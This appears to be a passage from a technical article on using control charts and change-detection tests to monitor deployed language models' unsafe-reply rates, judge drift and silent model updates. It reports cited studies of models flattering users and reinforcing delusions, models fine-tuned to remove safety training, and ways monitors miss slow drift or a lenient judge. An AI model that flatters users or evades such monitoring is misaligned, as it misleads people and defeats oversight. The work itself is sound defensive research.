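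These averages hide large differences between the populations. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one population, in which the chart also detected every shift. Seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, which had no false alarms. That population had the noisiest baseline, so the method gave it the highest threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may fail on another, and recommend no default. An operator should choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the chart on the population it will monitor.

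The chart's design probably contributed to the false alarms. Its allowance was only about 0.1σ, and its baseline had eight windows, which leaves an error of about 0.35σ in the center line. If the center line is too low by that amount, the sum rises by about 0.25σ per window even when the behavior rate hasn't changed. In the refusal test, the error after a 30-day baseline is about 0.18σ, well below the allowance of 0.5σ.

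### When failures are rare

The p-chart's limits are reliable only if the daily count of unsafe replies is roughly normally distributed, which it isn't when unsafe replies are rare. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a day's sample of 500 replies contains an average of 0.5 unsafe replies. The upper three-sigma limit is 0.52 percent, so the chart signals at three unsafe replies. An unchanged model reaches that count on 1.4 percent of days, causing a false alarm about every 70 days instead of the 370 expected under a normal distribution. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never signal an improvement.

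SAS's *PCHART Statement* offers limits based on exact probabilities instead of standard errors. These give the true false-alarm rate, but the developer must still set the limit at a whole number of failures. Signaling at four failures instead of three lengthens the time between false alarms to about 575 days, but it also lengthens the average wait to detect a tripled failure rate from 5 days to 15.

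The alternative is to chart the number of replies between failures. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the average gap is 1,000 replies. The chart signals when failures come unusually close together, and the developer can plot a point after each failure instead of waiting for the end of the day. A single gap is weak evidence that the rate has risen, though. To keep false alarms about a year apart, the chart could signal only when a failure came within five replies of the last one. It would then take about 45 days to detect a tripled rate.

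Counting the replies needed to reach several failures works much better. Suppose the developer plots a point after every fourth failure, which takes 4,000 replies on average, and the chart signals if the four failures took 1,040 replies or fewer. False alarms then come about every 370 days, and the chart detects a tripled rate in about a week. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, cite work on such charts going back to the 1990s. That work assumes that items fail independently, with a constant probability.

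At such low rates, a person can also check every flagged reply before plotting, which removes most of the judge's false alarms.

### Repeating a fixed set of probes

So far, the developer has drawn fresh probes every day. Many developers would rather repeat the same 500, which is simpler and makes the days more comparable. The usual limits are then often too wide, because the formula p(1 − p) / n includes variation from drawing different probes, which a fixed set doesn't have. In a fixed set, a probe that always passes or always fails adds nothing to the day-to-day variation.

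In the extreme case, the same 20 probes fail every day and the chart is a flat line at 4 percent. If an update makes ten more probes fail every day, the line jumps to 6 percent and stays there. This is below the limit of 6.6 percent, so the p-chart never signals the 50 percent increase in failures, even though anyone looking at the chart could see it.

A more realistic set might have 470 probes that never fail, 10 that always fail and 20 that fail half the time. The average is still 4 percent, but only the last 20 probes vary. The standard deviation of the daily count is √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2 failures, about half of the 4.4 that the usual formula gives. Correct limits would be about 2.7 and 5.3 percent. If ten of the probes that never failed started to fail every time, the count would cross the correct upper limit on the first day 94 percent of the time, but would take about 17 days on average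 to cross the usual one. Larsen's results suggest that sets like this are common, since most requests drew the same label every time.

Statisticians call this underdispersion, meaning that the data vary less than the binomial formula predicts. The opposite, overdispersion, occurs when the underlying rate changes from day to day. Minitab's *Overdispersion and underdispersion* points out that an ordinary p-chart assumes a constant rate, although outside influences usually cause it to vary somewhat. For a language model, these influences could include differences between servers, such as those Kaplan found.

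Suppose such influences move the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. False alarms would come roughly every 110 days with 500 fresh probes a day, but about once a week with 5,000, because the larger sample narrows the control limits without reducing the movement in the true rate. *Overdispersion in health care performance data* (Mohammed and Laney, 2006) describes the same problem in hospital statistics, where very large samples put the limits so close together that an "inappropriately" large number of points fall outside them.

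Laney's p′ chart (pronounced "p-prime") estimates the actual variation from the data. The developer converts each baseline day's rate to a number of standard errors from the center line, averages the absolute differences between successive days, and divides by 1.128. The result, σz, multiplies the width of the usual limits:

limits = center line ± 3 × σz × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A σz of 1 leaves the limits unchanged. The fixed set above would have a σz of about 0.5, and an overdispersed series would have one above 1. In Minitab's example, with about 2,500 observations per point, several points fall outside the ordinary limits but none fall outside Laney's. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* says that suspiciously tight limits on an ordinary chart may mean the correction is needed.

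The two kinds of error can also cancel each other out. If the rate on the realistic fixed set moved with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, the total variation would match the binomial formula, and the ordinary limits would look right by coincidence.

Laney's correction can also hide a problem that the developer could fix, because it treats day-to-day movement as a common cause. Quality Digest describes the correction as a change in the definition of what belongs together in a sample. If the model is less safe on busy servers, for example, the wider limits would make those days look normal. It makes sense to look for the source of a high σz before accepting it.

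### Autocorrelation

The p-chart also assumes that successive items are independent, a condition listed in Washington University in St. Louis' *Control Charts for Attributes*. Results from live requests to a model are probably autocorrelated, meaning that results close together in time resemble each other. One user may send thirty versions of the same harmful request in an hour, and if the model complies with one, it is more likely to comply with the others.

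*A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification* (Pestana and Brilhante, 2026) gives an example of the trouble this can cause, from a potato-chip factory where sensors read the temperature of the frying oil every 15 seconds. Successive readings had a correlation of 0.634. Pestana and Brilhante averaged the eight readings from each two-minute frying cycle and plotted the averages on a three-sigma chart. In theory, the chart should have given a false alarm about every 12 hours of production, or about every 229 days if it needed two points in a row outside the limits. Yet it signaled under both rules on a day when the factory had no reason to stop the line.

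Pestana and Brilhante blame messy data and treat the averages as roughly independent. Correlation within each cycle is another likely cause. If that correlation fades steadily with time, averages of eight such readings vary about 1.8 times as much as averages of eight independent ones, so limits calculated for independent readings would be far too narrow. Limits on a chart of live traffic would also be too narrow if they were calculated as though each request were independent. Sampling at most one request per user per day would remove much of the correlation.

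Laney's correction doesn't reliably account for correlation between days. If the rate drifts slowly up and down, neighboring days are similar, and the differences between them understate how much the rate varies over a month.

### Watching many charts at once

A developer will often want a separate chart for each hazard category, because the overall rate can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose the 500 daily probes are spread evenly over 12 hazard categories, the number in AILuminate. If the failure rate in one category triples from 4 to 12 percent, the overall rate rises only to 4.7 percent, and the overall p-chart takes about 50 days to signal.

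Twelve separate charts produce more false alarms. If each produces one every 370 days, the developer gets one about every 31 days. Restoring the overall interval to 370 days requires widening each chart's limits from 3 to about 3.7 standard errors. Even with 500 probes per category, the average wait to detect a rise from 4 to 6 percent then grows from four days to about nine. Another approach, which Nguyen and Wang trace to work from 2009, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. This suits a developer who is willing to investigate a few false signals as long as most signals are real.

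Small categories also need enough labels. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that divides a limited number of labels between inputs where a prediction model recently made large errors and inputs that nobody had checked for a while. EWMA charts then track the errors. The method detected local changes with fewer labels on synthetic data and on UK electricity prices. A safety team could direct human reviewers this way, but it would need a separate random sample to get an unbiased overall rate, because reviewers would be checking replies chosen for looking suspicious.

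### A bound that doesn't need independence

Nguyen and Wang proved that a chart can limit false alarms without assuming anything about how the days are related. Each point on their chart is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as that day's if nothing has changed. The chart signals when the p-value is at or below a chosen level α.

The proof starts from the fact that an unchanged process has at most a probability α of signaling on any given day. The probability of at least one false alarm in the first m days is then at most mα, however the days depend on each other. Adding up the resulting probabilities of getting through each day without a signal gives

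average run length ≥ (1 + 1/α) / 2.

For α = 0.0027, false alarms come at least 186 days apart on average. If the probability of a false alarm also stays at or below α whatever happened on earlier days, the bound rises to 1/α, or 370 days. Dependence between days can therefore shorten the expected interval by at most about half.

The bound is useful when every day's result is compared with the same estimated baseline, since a chance error in the baseline then affects all later points. But it requires each day's p-value to be correct, and a p-value from the binomial formula is wrong if the replies within a day are correlated or if the servers change the rate.

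Nguyen and Wang also built EWMA-like charts that allow any dependence among the p-values, but these charts are less sensitive. The simplest version plots up to twice the weighted average of the p-values. Ten days in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence of a change if the days were independent. This chart would plot about 0.02 and give no signal at α = 0.0027, because without independence, all ten low p-values could result from the same chance event.

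### Fixed probes and live traffic

When a control chart tracks a fixed probe set, the inputs can't change, so a signal points to a change in the model, its serving system or the judge. A chart of live traffic tracks the rate that users experience, but that rate can also shift when users send different inputs.

Suppose a model replies unsafely to 2 percent of ordinary requests and 22 percent of deliberate attacks, and attacks make up 10 percent of the traffic. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 percent. If attacks grow to 20 percent of the traffic, the rate rises to 6 percent although the model hasn't changed. A chart of fixed probes would stay level. More seriously, it would also stay level if users discovered a new kind of attack that the probes don't include.

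Charting both live traffic and fixed probes helps the developer find out why the behavior rate rose. A rise on both charts suggests a change in the model, the servers or the judge, and having the judge relabel stored replies can show whether the judge is responsible. A rise only on the live-traffic chart suggests new kinds of requests. The limits for live traffic need to allow for correlated requests and varying daily volumes, while those for fixed probes need to be based on the probes' own smaller variation.

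### Evidence on language models

There is little published evidence that these charts work for monitoring the safety of deployed language models. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor refusals, unsafe replies and other behavior over time, with alarms calibrated to a known false-alarm rate. The article is conceptual and reports no data. The measured results above come from medical images, synthetic patients and electricity prices.

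*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM within single answers instead of from day to day. It uses CUSUM to detect when a small language model's mathematical reasoning is going wrong, so that the software can back up and try again. A threshold of 11.4 raised an alarm on 4.8 percent of healthy answers to one set of problems. A harder set required a threshold of 47.7 for a similar rate, 4.7 percent. As in Roy and colleagues' simulation, a threshold that suits one set of data may not suit another.

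Statistics software vendors publish tables of run lengths, which are sound when the data meet their idealized assumptions. Vendors of AI monitoring advertise that their products detect drift, but this claim means little unless they also report an in-control average run length and a detection delay for a shift of stated size, both measured on data like the customer's.

A developer can estimate how often a chart signals falsely by drawing whole days at random from a long baseline and running the chart on the reshuffled series, although the shuffling removes any correlation between days. To measure how long the chart takes to detect a real change, the developer can switch the test to a version of the model with a known change, such as one that Kaplan trained on harmful advice, and count the days until the chart signals.

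## When the model, its users or its judge change

Control limits taken from a baseline period are useful only if the process keeps behaving as it did then. Statisticians call a process stationary if the probabilities of its results don't depend on when someone measures it. A stationary process still varies from day to day, but the pattern of variation is the same in September as in March.

Four things can make a safety test nonstationary:

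- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- the serving system, meaning the hardware, software, settings and standing instructions that turn the weights into replies
- the incoming requests
- the judge

Suppose a request x makes up a share w(x) of the input and draws an unsafe reply with probability q(x). The judge catches a share c of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. Then

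measured rate = Σ w(x) × [c × q(x) + f × (1 − q(x))],

where the sum runs over all requests. New weights or a new serving system change q, new habits among users change w, and a new judge changes c and f. A control chart plots only the total, so it can't show which of them moved.

### Changes behind a fixed name

OpenAI lets developers' software send requests directly to the model in its ChatGPT app through an API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the API endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with a benchmark run from mid-August. Both runs used the same 14 opening prompts, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for negative behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and positive behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting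 outside help. The endpoint's ratio of negative to positive behavior went from about 10 to 1 in August to about 1 to 10 in October.

The corresponding ChatGPT-4o endpoint scored about the same in both months. If the simulated user or the grader had changed, its scores would probably have changed too, so the likely cause is a change in ChatGPT-5's weights or serving system, though outsiders can't tell which. An endpoint named "latest" is meant to serve the current version, not a fixed one, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can behave differently the next day. But a certificate for such an endpoint would have been badly out of date within two months.

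The same study suggests that the serving system can strongly affect a model's behavior. ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the app, and the app version suggested outside help 40 times as often as the API version, although OpenAI presents the models in the two as the same or nearly so. These comparisons are based on 14 conversations for each model and interface.

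Concern about silent changes goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those versions were openly labeled as different. The 2023 comparison is therefore evidence that updates change behavior, but not that a provider changed a model without changing its version name.

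Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's serving system in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks.

### Daily and weekly cycles

A model could also be worse at busy times, for example if its provider saves computing power by sending some requests to a compressed version. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles by giving one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63, with no upward or downward trend.

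Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths. Six wavelengths passed their significance test, including ones near a week and near a day. They attribute 20.3 percent of the variance to these waves, which together would move the average score by up to 0.14 points from peak to trough.

The evidence for real cycles is weaker than it sounds. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have a variance of about

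0.26² / 10 ≈ 0.0068.

The study's figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. Random sampling explains nearly all of it, so cycles could hardly account for a fifth. Any random series also contains some apparent waves. Tschisgale and Wulff found six significant wavelengths, but they tested about 88 at the 5 percent level each, so about four would pass by chance.

The advice to spread measurements evenly over a full week is still sensible, because following it takes almost no extra effort. If a developer always ran the refusal test at 3 a.m., any daily cycle would bias every result by the same amount, and the control chart would not show the bias.

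### Changing requests and changing judges

Evidence about changing requests is harder to get, because providers hold most of the data. Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis from September 2025, in which 70 percent of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, a share that had risen quickly over the previous year. Such a shift can alter the unsafe rate of an unchanged model. It can also make an unchanged judge less accurate, for example if users start discussing a subject on which it is too lenient. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fall in a fixed judge's agreement with people that occurs because the cases are different.

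The judge can also change, sometimes because of a small edit to its instructions. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored replies under three versions of its instructions. The mean score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. All eight replies failed a format check under the first version, and none did under the other two. Eight replies are too few to show how often this happens, but since each version scored the same replies, the instructions are the obvious cause.

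A new judge model can have an equally large effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used several models to review the same 24 research papers. With one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95 percent of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21 percent. Telling both models that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted didn't bring their acceptance rates closer together. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

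Newer judges aren't consistently stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five version updates changed the scores models gave to essays. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 moved the scores 45 points in one direction, and updating from 4.5 to 4.6 moved them 133 points in the other. The larger shift equals two thirds of a grade step on each of the five skills the judges rated.

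A shift in the average is also the easiest kind of change to correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* distinguishes three kinds of change that need different responses.

| What changes in the new judge | What the tester sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | Scores rise or fall, but items keep their order | Convert between the old and new scales |
| The order of items | Some items overtake others | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
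| The ability to tell items apart | Nearly all items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The judge changed when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 in scoring research proposals. The new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a tester who read only the explanations could have missed the problem. On a small set of code reviews, the same model still distinguished good items from bad.

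### Rescoring a reference set

Factories check a gauge by regularly measuring a master part of known size. If the reading changes, the gauge has changed. Evaluators can check a judge the same way, by having it regularly rescore a stored set of replies with human labels. Changes to the model's weights, servers or users can't affect these replies, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

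In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this method on streams of 1,200 scored replies, with a change after the 300th. After every five replies, the current judge rescored one of 200 reference items. A second monitor checked the scores of new replies for signs that the product was getting worse.

Li's test treats evidence that the judge has changed as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one unit and bets before each rescoring that the judge has changed in a particular way, such as becoming harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler makes no money on average. The probability of turning one unit into 100 is then at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the betting continues. Li ran ten such series of bets, one in each direction for each of five kinds of score, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. The total probability of a false alarm is therefore at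 most 10 percent, even though the tester checks after every item.

A more common method is to repeat a significance test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. This gave false alarms on 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the overall chance grows with every repeat.

In the first experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly. The reference set revealed the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 replies. On a second data set, of text summaries, it revealed the change in 50 of 60 runs. These runs were a fairly easy test of attribution, because a more lenient judge can't make the product look worse.

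In a harder experiment, Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which lowered its scores and made the product appear to decline. If the product monitor signaled first, the method waited for up to 300 more replies to see whether the reference set would signal too. It correctly identified the judge's change in 110 of 120 runs. The product had also become worse in half of those runs. When both change, the method reports only the judge's change, so the tester still has to recheck the product after correcting the judge.

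A small reference set can give false confidence. With 50 items and one rescoring every 20 replies, Li's method attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The full-sized version cost about 64 percent as much as having the expensive judge score every reply.

For a rare behavior, the reference set also needs many safe replies. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 4 percent and the judge catches 95 percent of unsafe replies and flags 2 percent of safe ones. The measured rate is

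0.95 × 4 + 0.02 × 96 ≈ 5.7 percent.

If the judge starts flagging only 1 percent of safe replies, the measured rate falls to 4.8 percent, and a model that failed the 5 percent limit seems to pass. With 100 safe replies in the reference set, false alarms would drop from about two to about one, a change that would be easy to miss. With 2,000 safe replies, they would drop from about 40 to about 20, which would be easier to notice.

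Reference items can also misstate the size of a change if they differ from ordinary ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 reference items, but by only 0.11 on 220 ordinary ones. It gave lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones, so the average shift depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals. When the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the reference items understated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on those items and 0.73 on a larger set.

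A fixed reference set also can't reveal that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of cases, so people need to label new examples. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system where people label about 300 new items every week. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. The standard deviation measures how much the raters differ, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard. However, careless or poorly trained raters would widen the allowed gap and let a bad judge pass.

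### Asking only whether the model has changed

A full safety test is expensive to run every hour, but several much cheaper tests check only whether the model behind an interface is still the same. Log-probability tracking (Chauvin et al., 2025) sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test averages several readings for each token, compares the averages from two periods, and checks whether the difference is larger than randomly regrouping the readings would produce.

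In experiments on five open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions. The test was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation and changes the weights much less. It also needs the provider to reveal the probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did so.

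Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the version of GPT-4o in the physics study. That doesn't rule out a daily cycle, because the method compared whole days with each other. The researchers contacted four providers, but none confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

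The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removes the need for probabilities by using prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the scores are equal, so each token comes up half the time, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1 its share rises only to 50.25 percent. At temperature 0.001 the same difference is magnified a thousandfold, and its share becomes

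1 / (1 + e^(−0.01 / 0.001)) ≈ 99.995 percent.

A prompt that used to give two different answers now nearly always gives one. To find prompts that give different answers, testers can send many short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers vary. This worked for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

Hourly checks with five prompts and three replies to each would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on nine open models, a changed model gave a higher reading than an unchanged one 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

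### Testing for a shift in behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test behavior more closely related to safety. Their method sends the same prompts to the original and current versions of a model and scores each reply from 0 to 1 on a behavior such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores tend to come from which version, then bets on the next batch as Li's gambler does. The test signals a change if the bets turn one unit into 20, which has at most a 5 percent chance of ever happening if the two versions behave alike.

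The tester can also set a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. The method then divides the winnings by e^ε after every prompt. With ε = 0.05, the bettor must gain more than about 5 percent per prompt to make money, which it can't do when the versions are nearly alike.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80 percent of cases even for the versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time. The test needs full replies to many prompts and a judge to score them, so it is much more expensive than sending the model a single letter.

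### When a change in outputs is not a change in safety

In one of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues flagged in 2025, the output tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. The probable cause was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that translates between text and tokens. New chips or faster software can also trigger the test, which can't distinguish them from new weights. Even a real change to the weights, such as an update that improves a model's French, may have nothing to do with safety.

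Richter and colleagues' test measures behavior directly, but it checks only whether two distributions of scores differ, not whether the new one is worse, so a model that became less toxic would also trigger it.

The cheap tests can also miss changes that matter. A provider could shorten replies without altering the first token, or send only certain kinds of requests to a different model. In Kaplan's drift study, turning off reasoning exposed a 30-point shift in answers about self-interest, although the weights were the same in both conditions. A test based on the letter "x" does not measure the size of such an effect.

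These tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to repeat a safety evaluation. The 37 suspected changes in 2025 average about 0.9 per endpoint per year, so most developers could afford to repeat the full evaluation after every alarm. Until they repeat it, the old certificate can't be relied on, because the version it described may no longer be running, though the alarm doesn't show that the new version exceeds the limit.

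### Fixed and moving baselines

Some systems, such as AI agents with a memory, are supposed to change their behavior as they learn from experience. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five such agents that asked each other questions from a set of 50. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, and the agents could keep up only by learning from each other. At every step, the researchers reduced all the agents' answers to one number and plotted it on a control chart.

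With limits fixed on steps 100 to 300, the chart signaled repeatedly as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps kept most points within them. Helm and colleagues conclude that a group of agents that learns needs a moving baseline to keep false alarms at a reasonable level.

With a moving baseline, however, the chart has only a limited time to detect a sudden, lasting shift. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window has filled with new data, the chart signals no more often than it would if nothing had happened. The proof assumes that results are independent and otherwise stationary, which wasn't true of the simulated agents, but the reason is general. Once every point in the baseline comes from after the shift, the chart has no older data to compare new results with.

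In the refusal test, suppose the unsafe rate jumps from 4 to 5 percent and stays there. A p-chart with fixed limits has about a 76 percent chance of signaling within 30 days, and will signal eventually. If the limits come from the previous 30 days, the chance is about 40 percent, and after that 5 percent becomes the baseline.

A slow drift is even harder to see. Suppose users' requests gradually become more difficult and the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, from 4 percent to 7 percent over 300 days. A fixed chart has about an 80 percent chance of signaling by day 100, when the rate reaches 5 percent. The center line of a 30-day moving baseline, however, lags the true rate by at most about 0.16 points. That is less than a fifth of the standard error of a day's result, so a chart with this baseline signals only slightly more often than it would without drift.

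Helm and colleagues also show that a moving baseline can miss deliberate change if it is slow enough.

### Adding a fixed outer limit

An evaluator can keep a fixed outer limit beside the moving baseline. The moving chart is then for detecting sudden changes, and the outer limit sets how far the process may move in total. Helm and colleagues don't test this combination, but they conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both accept all genuine learning and detect all harmful drift. A fixed limit doesn't disprove that, because a limit tight enough to catch all harmful drift would also flag some genuine learning.

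But the conflict is much milder for an unsafe rate than for the quantity that Helm and colleagues plotted. Their number summarizes everything the agents say, so a move in either direction could mean learning or harm. With an unsafe rate, an increase is bad, and the developer has already set a limit. If an agent's learning pushes its unsafe rate above 5 percent, the developer needs to know, even if the learning was legitimate.

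The outer limit should apply to an average over many days, since a single day's result can exceed 5 percent by chance. In the slow drift above, the average of the last 30 days has a standard error of less than 0.2 points and passes 5 percent at about day 115, when the moving chart would still look normal. A model that starts at 1 percent could become almost five times as unsafe without crossing any limit, so a developer who wants earlier warning can set a second fixed limit closer to the starting rate.

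A fixed limit also works only if the judge applies the same standard over time. If the judge becomes more lenient as the model becomes less safe, the measured rate can stay below 5 percent indefinitely. The developer therefore has to rescore the reference set on the same schedule as the chart. When a new judge replaces the old one, both should label the same replies for a while so that the developer can tell how much of any jump in the measured rate comes from the switch.

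## What a capability index says about a safety rate

Once a factory's process is stable, engineers usually sum up how well its output meets the specification in a single number, called a capability index.

### Cp and Cpk

The simplest index, Cp, divides the width of the specification by the width of the process. If USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits and σ is the standard deviation of single parts, then

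Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ.

The formula uses six standard deviations because 99.73 percent of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. Suppose a shaft must measure 20 mm, give or take 0.04 mm, and the machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. Cp is then 0.08 / 0.06 = 1.33. According to NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a process with this value makes 64 bad parts per million if its mean is exactly midway between the limits.

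Cp ignores where the process is centered. Cpk corrects this by using the distance from the process mean μ to the nearer limit:

Cpk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ].

If the average shaft size rises to 20.01 mm, Cp stays at 1.33, but Cpk falls to 0.03 / 0.03 = 1.00 and the failure rate rises to about 1,350 per million. When a requirement has only one limit, Cpk is the distance to that limit divided by 3σ.

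The usual benchmark is a Cpk of at least 1.33, which means the nearer limit is at least four standard deviations from the mean. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay's *Understanding Process Capability Indices* quotes it from QS-9000, a quality standard for car-industry suppliers that applied it to stable processes with normally distributed data.

Steiner and colleagues show that when a process is unstable, its capability index depends on which variation is counted. In their example, engineers measured the diameter of 100 shafts in 25 groups of four, and one group fell outside the control limits. The variation within groups gave an index of 1.71, but the total variation gave 1.32, which is too low under the standard's rules for approving new parts. They recommend using the total, because the customer receives all of the variation. A developer who ran a safety test many times in one afternoon would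 similarly miss any differences between days.

### Control limits and specification limits

Unlike control limits, specification limits come from the customer or the design, as JMP explains. They also apply to individual parts, as Sutherland notes in a university lecture on quality engineering, while many control charts plot averages.

Mixing up the two kinds of limit can make a bad process look excellent. If the shafts had a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, one in 22 would fall outside the specification. The average of four shafts varies half as much, so it would fall outside only about 63 times in a million.

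The mistake is easy to make with a safety rate because the 5 percent limit applies to many replies together. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 4 percent, and the developer treats each day's measured rate as a part and 5 percent as the upper specification limit. With 500 replies a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points, so the index is 1 / (3 × 0.88) = 0.38. The index rises to 1.20 with 5,000 replies a day and 3.8 with 50,000 because larger samples reduce the standard deviation, even though the model's true unsafe rate is still 4 percent.

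### Pass/fail behavior has no spread

To avoid this, the index has to describe individual replies. But if each reply is simply safe or unsafe, there is no distance from a limit and no spread of measurements to compare it with. *Trends and Practices in Process Capability Studies* (Saha and Maiti, 2015) points out that none of the usual indices can be used on such data.

The common workaround converts the failure rate into a normal score. It asks how many standard deviations from the mean a limit would have to be for a normal distribution to have that share of its output beyond it. With one limit and a failure rate p,

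index = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / 3,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a rate of 0.1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09 and the index is 1.03. Saha and Maiti describe a version by Borges and Ho that splits the failures between two limits and gives 1.10 for the same rate, so anyone who reports such an index should state which version it is.

| Unsafe rate | Index (one limit) |
|---|---|
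| 5 percent | 0.55 |
| 4 percent | 0.58 |
| 1 percent | 0.78 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.03 |
| 32 per million | 1.33 |
| 3.4 per million | 1.50 |
| 1 per billion | 2.00 |

The capability index adds no information to the safety rate. Each rate has exactly one index, so ranking models by either gives the same order.

The conversion also leaves out the developer's maximum failure rate of 5 percent, whereas a factory's index compares the output with the customer's limit. A model with a 4 percent failure rate meets the developer's requirement but gets an index of 0.58, far below the benchmark of 1.33. A target of 1.33 would allow at most 32 failures per million replies, and demonstrating a rate that low takes nearly 100,000 replies without a failure.

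The index also makes large differences in the rate look small. In the refusal test, 20 unsafe replies out of 500 gave a range from 2.2 to 5.8 percent. The upper end is more than two and a half times the lower, but the index is 0.52 at the upper end and 0.67 at the lower.

### When a graded harm score helps

A developer can learn something new from an index if the judge grades how harmful each reply is. Suppose the judge scores every reply from 0 to 100, and the developer decides that no reply should score above 60. Two models both average 20, but the standard deviation is 10 for model A and 13 for model B. Their indices are 40 / 30 = 1.33 and 40 / 39 = 1.03. If the scores are normally distributed, about 32 of A's replies per million will exceed the limit, compared with about 1,000 of B's.

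A test with 500 replies from each model would probably find no failures, so pass/fail labels couldn't separate the models.Scores could still separate them, because every reply helps to estimate the standard deviation, and 500 replies estimate it to within about 3 percent.

Errors by the judge widen the spread and lower the index:

observed index = true index × √(1 − error share of the variance).

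In the harm-rating example, measurement error made up 40 percent of the variance. That much error would make a true index of 1.33 appear to be 1.03, and the implied failure rate would rise from 32 to about 1,000 per million.

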